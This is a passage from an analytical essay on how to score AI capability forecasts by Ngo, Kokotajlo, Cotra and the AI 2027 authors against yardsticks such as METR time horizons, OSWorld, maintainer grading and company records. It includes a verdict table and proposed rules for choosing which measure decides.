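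The score also depends on what "beat" means. An agent that succeeds half the time does not beat a worker who almost always finishes a ten-minute job. Suppose the agent needs a 95% success rate on that job. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, the 95% horizon is about a thirty-seventh of the 50% horizon, so agents would need a 50% horizon of a little over six hours. The best models passed that length between November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and February 2026 (Opus 4.6), very close to the deadline. This is suggestive at best, because METR's data can't pin down a 95% horizon.

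But "any human" suggests a lower required success rate if the claim is about breadth, as Ngo said of a neighbouring prediction. Someone who had to do ten-minute jobs from every department of a company would fail many of them, so an agent with a middling success rate might do better. Ngo's wording therefore fits a required rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

Read literally, the claim is false. At the end of 2025 the best agent still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple tasks. Nearly a year later, Newsroom America reported that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. That isn't typical office work, but it is done on a computer, and scoring one argument probably takes minutes. On this reading the forecast was at least 11 months too early, and it may stay false for years, because a single task that models still fail is enough to make it false.

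Acceptance grading gives a date close to Ngo's. When maintainers judged the patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had a 50% horizon of eight minutes. At either METR's usual growth rate or the slower rate in the maintainer study, the horizon would have reached ten minutes in November or December. That date is very uncertain. If the sixfold gap between tests and maintainers also held on METR's own tasks, it would have done so in February 2025. Extrapolating from GPT-5's two-minute horizon instead would put the date around June 2026. The patches were also code, which Ngo's typical office worker doesn't write.

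Ngo's forecast follows the expected pattern. It is too late by the 50% horizon, nearly on time according to human judges, and too early by its literal wording, with more than two years between the extremes. If we use Ngo's own preferred date of around spring 2025, every error becomes seven or eight months more positive. The forecast is then about on time by the 80% horizon on METR's tasks and slightly too early by the evidence from OSWorld and the maintainers.

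### The table of verdicts

The ranges below for METR's horizons include the extra five months at each end for errors in human times. A negative error means the forecast was too late.

| Forecast | Yardstick | Crossing date (range) | Error in months (range) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo: ten-minute computer tasks, by end of 2025 | 50% horizon | August 2024 (December 2023 to July 2025) | −16 (−24 to −5) | too late |
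| | 80% horizon | February 2025 (September 2024 to September 2025) | −10 (−15 to −3) | too late |
| | OSWorld, 50% to 80% success | July 2025 to March 2026 | −6 to +3 | on time |
| | Acceptance grading | about December 2025 (February 2025 to June 2026) | 0 (−10 to +6) | on time |
| | Randomized trials | | | does not apply |
| | Company records | by March 2026 | +3 at most | not yet settled |
| | Literal wording | not by December 2026 | at least +11 | too early |
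| Survey: payment website feasible, by end of 2028 | 50% horizon, eight-hour site | February 2026 (June 2025 to April 2027) | −34 (−42 to −20) | too late |
| | 80% horizon, eight-hour site | about December 2026 (May 2026 to July 2027) | −24 (−31 to −17) | too late |
| | Acceptance grading | no direct test | | not yet settled |
| | Randomized trials | | | does not apply |
| | Company records | no comparable work | | not yet settled |
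| Kokotajlo: assistants that work and sell, in 2026 | 50% horizon, one-hour tasks | February 2025 (September 2024 to September 2025) | −11 (−16 to −4) | too late |
| | 80% horizon, one-hour tasks | February 2026 (June 2025 to July 2026) | 0 (−7 to 0) | on time |
| | Acceptance grading | during 2026 | 0 | on time |
| | Randomized trials | about early 2026 | 0 | on time |
| | Company records (sales) | by September 2025 | −4 or more | too late |

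We can't settle Ngo's claim with OpenAI's logs because the comparison starts too late. In March 2026 the calculated 50% horizon inside the company was already about 50 minutes and the 80% horizon about 13 minutes, so both had passed ten minutes at some unknown earlier date.

The survey doesn't say how long its website would take a person to build, and the table assumes a working day. If it took an afternoon, the 50% time horizon would have reached it around November 2025. A site that takes several weeks is beyond what METR's first suites could measure, but other evidence suggests that agents can build one if the result is easy to check. Cotra cites agents that wrote a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on easily checked software engineering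 (SWE) tasks is about 20 times the one on METR's suite. By that estimate, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about six work weeks on easily checked ones. It is easy to check whether a test payment goes through but not whether the site is secure, and nobody has had developers judge a sample of agent-built payment sites.

The one-hour length for Kokotajlo's assistants is also an assumption, and with a ten-minute length his forecast would be too late at 80% as well. The verdict on acceptance is based on the steep rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index between October 2025 and November 2026. "Various serious economic tasks" seems a fair description of the index's freelance projects, though Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. On sales, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's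 statement that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Kokotajlo's whole sentence comes true when its later part does, so it was on time. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, which grades his chapters for 2022 to 2024, judges that he had, if anything, underestimated capabilities.

### Forecasts that named their measure

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon needed much less restating, because Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence specified the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 because recent progress might be faster.

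Cotra revised the forecast in March after looking at individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. The new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, though it might not be possible to measure one that long.

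If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7. That is three quarters of a doubling, or under three months at the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports. The result is right at Cotra's original 80th percentile. The corrected guess from March looks further off so far, since 40 hours would have to grow two and a half times to reach 100. The forecast period has a few weeks left, and stronger models came out in November, so the final figure may be higher.

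Naming the measure settled who judges the work, the success rate and which person the agent is compared with, but not which tasks are used. Cotra pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours and that this would change the mix somewhat, but chose not to worry about it. One person's working time may also stop being a good measure of difficulty. Most projects that take a person months can be split among several people, so a long horizon may reflect an agent's ability to do many shorter tasks in a row. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take.

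Some of Cotra's looser forecasts were hard to score because they had no set measure. In January, Cotra made ten of these, rating five about 80% likely to happen by the end of 2026 and five about 20% likely. Cotra published scores for them in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), relying heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol. "Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 IMO", the international school mathematics olympiad, was clearly met, because several AI systems got full marks in July. Writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch was disputed. Agents had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that they could explain one well enough to write the paper. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it, Sol thought this probably hadn't happened, and Cotra called it unclear.

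*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on these measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

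They measured coding progress by METR's 80% horizon. On that measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers had seen only the graph. A comment on tdo's post about GPT-5 pointed out that the line reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best 80% horizon on METR's larger suite was then 42 minutes, for Opus 4.5, which is two and a half doublings short. The forecast shown by the published line was therefore nine to eleven months too early.

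The better score is also weak evidence that growth will speed up as forecast, because the trajectory that matched reality in 2025 had barely started to bend upwards by then. In the same February post, the central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026, while a similar trajectory in the forecasters' newer model reaches about a year of work. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog asked which of these was the prediction. If the best 80% horizon is now about eight hours, three work weeks are nearly four doublings away, or 14 months at the current rate, and a year of work is eight doublings away.

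The result is different for research speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's November estimate for Anthropic into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. METR estimated an overall speedup of two times but would not have been surprised by 1.3. The AI-driven part would then be only about 1.2, the level that one of their own calculations assumes for May 2026. So *AI 2027* is more than a year too early on the length of coding tasks, but it may be too late on research speed, which those tasks were supposed to predict.

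### Which yardstick should decide

The argument for letting benchmarks decide is that they produce dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. METR's horizons are also the only yardstick in the table that dates all three forecasts. But five of those six verdicts are "too late", and that result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's factor of 20 for easily checked tasks is more than four doublings, so a suite of such tasks would put the crossings for long tasks at least 15 months earlier. The same post estimates a shorter horizon for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than for METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of only about four for the easily checked tasks, so even people who follow this closely can misjudge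 how well results on one benchmark carry over to another.

Naam argues that field evidence should decide because forecasters relied on benchmarks only for lack of real-world data, which they now have. For claims about use, he is surely right. But field evidence gives a dated verdict in only four of the table's nine cases. It doesn't apply in two of the others and is unsettled in three, which leaves the survey forecast with no verdict at all. The maintainer study stops in September 2025 and OpenAI's comparison begins in March 2026, so neither covers a crossing between those dates. Field evidence also doesn't always make progress look slower, as the five-month lead over *AI 2027* shows. That lead comes from a company assessment in which, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

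If every measure distorts, the natural response is to report them all. Lewis compares what a benchmark reveals of true capability to a reflection in a funhouse mirror, and nobody has an undistorted image to check it against. The table is the best argument for doing this, since anyone who saw only one row for Ngo would be misled. It is also the best argument against stopping there. Ngo's seven rows include every verdict on the list, so an admirer and a critic could each quote one honestly. A scorer should publish all the rows but commit in advance to which of them leads:

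1. If the forecaster named a measure, use it, but only to settle what happened to that measure.
2. Otherwise, drop the yardsticks that don't fit the kind of claim. Trials of assisted workers can't overturn a verdict about what agents do alone.
3. Of those left, prefer the one whose tasks are most like the forecast's, even if a program grades them.
4. If two are equally close, prefer the one where people who need the work judge it.
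5. A yardstick with no crossing date can't overrule one that has a date, but it can make the verdict provisional.
6. If two yardsticks still disagree, report both and name the assumption that separates them.

Under these rules, OSWorld comes first for Ngo's forecast, which was on time. Kokotajlo's forecast was also on time, because the Remote Labor Index is closest to his economic tasks and sales had already arrived. The survey's website forecast was too late, but that verdict is provisional until developers review payment sites built by agents. The order of rules 3 and 4 is debatable, but swapping them would put the maintainers' patches first for Ngo without changing his verdict.

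### Common mistakes

Choosing the yardstick after seeing the result is a hard mistake to catch in one's own work. The usual sign is that the measure or threshold first appears in the same sentence as the score. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is appropriate in a live forecast, which should respond to evidence. Making the same change while scoring an old forecast would put the crossing date about seven months earlier without any new measurement.

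Present-tense claims that AI slows developers down by 19% usually repeat the 2025 trial's result without its date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how quickly such results go out of date. In this pilot, METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task and access to AI, so nobody could hold back the best tasks or refuse to work without AI. The pilot doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI, so it can't replace the 19% figure, but it shows that one average for "AI" hides large differences between models.

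A bad starting point can also cause opposite errors about uplift. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their prediction for software research uplift as behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025 after publishing. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, they said that uplift had clearly grown during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh. Estimates of the present level also vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites coding uplift figures ranging from METR's 1.04 times to a mean of four times in an Anthropic staff survey. Anyone scoring a growth forecast should check whether the grade compares predicted growth with actual growth or mixes in a revised baseline. Cotra's 2025 revenue forecast has the same problem. Cotra predicted $17 billion and the outcome was about $30.5 billion, but a friend thought the 2024 starting figure should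 have been about $6.4 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The same growth multiple would then have given a forecast of about $24 billion.

How long an agent keeps running does not measure its time horizon. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 first beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished a remake, *FireRed*, in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thought was not far from what a ten-year-old would need. Opus 4.7 took months because it was slow. Adding tasks together doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times.

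Low usage is weak evidence about ability when people have little reason to try. Cotra suspects that agents might already manage the birthday party, but only with more setup and computing cost than a child's party is worth. Companies would profit from an agent that could plan a wedding for 100 guests, however, and Cotra would expect to have heard about one, so the lack of news is some evidence that agents can't do it yet. Usage can also overstate ability, since customers may pay for agents that still need a lot of help. Before counting adoption for or against an ability, a scorer should ask who would have gained from using it and whether they knew they could.

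### A short form for reporting a verdict

The form below reports Ngo's forecast as of December 2026. The most important line is the one for what the scorer added, because a reader who disagrees with the verdict will usually find the reason there.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Ngo, 2023: more than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks beat any human on any ten-minute computer task |
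| Restated claim | Over a broad sample of ten-minute office tasks, an agent working alone does better on average than any one office worker |
| Added by the scorer | averaging over tasks; a success rate between 50% and 80% |
| Lead yardstick | OSWorld, the closest match to office computer work |
| Crossing date | July 2025 to March 2026 |
| Error | between −6 and +3 months |
| Verdict | on time |
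| Other verdicts | too late on METR's 50% and 80% horizons; on time when maintainers judge code; not yet settled from company records; too early if read literally |
| Main weakness | OSWorld has no ten-minute label, and a program grades it |
| What would change the verdict | a test in which employers judge ten-minute office tasks done by the models of 2025 |
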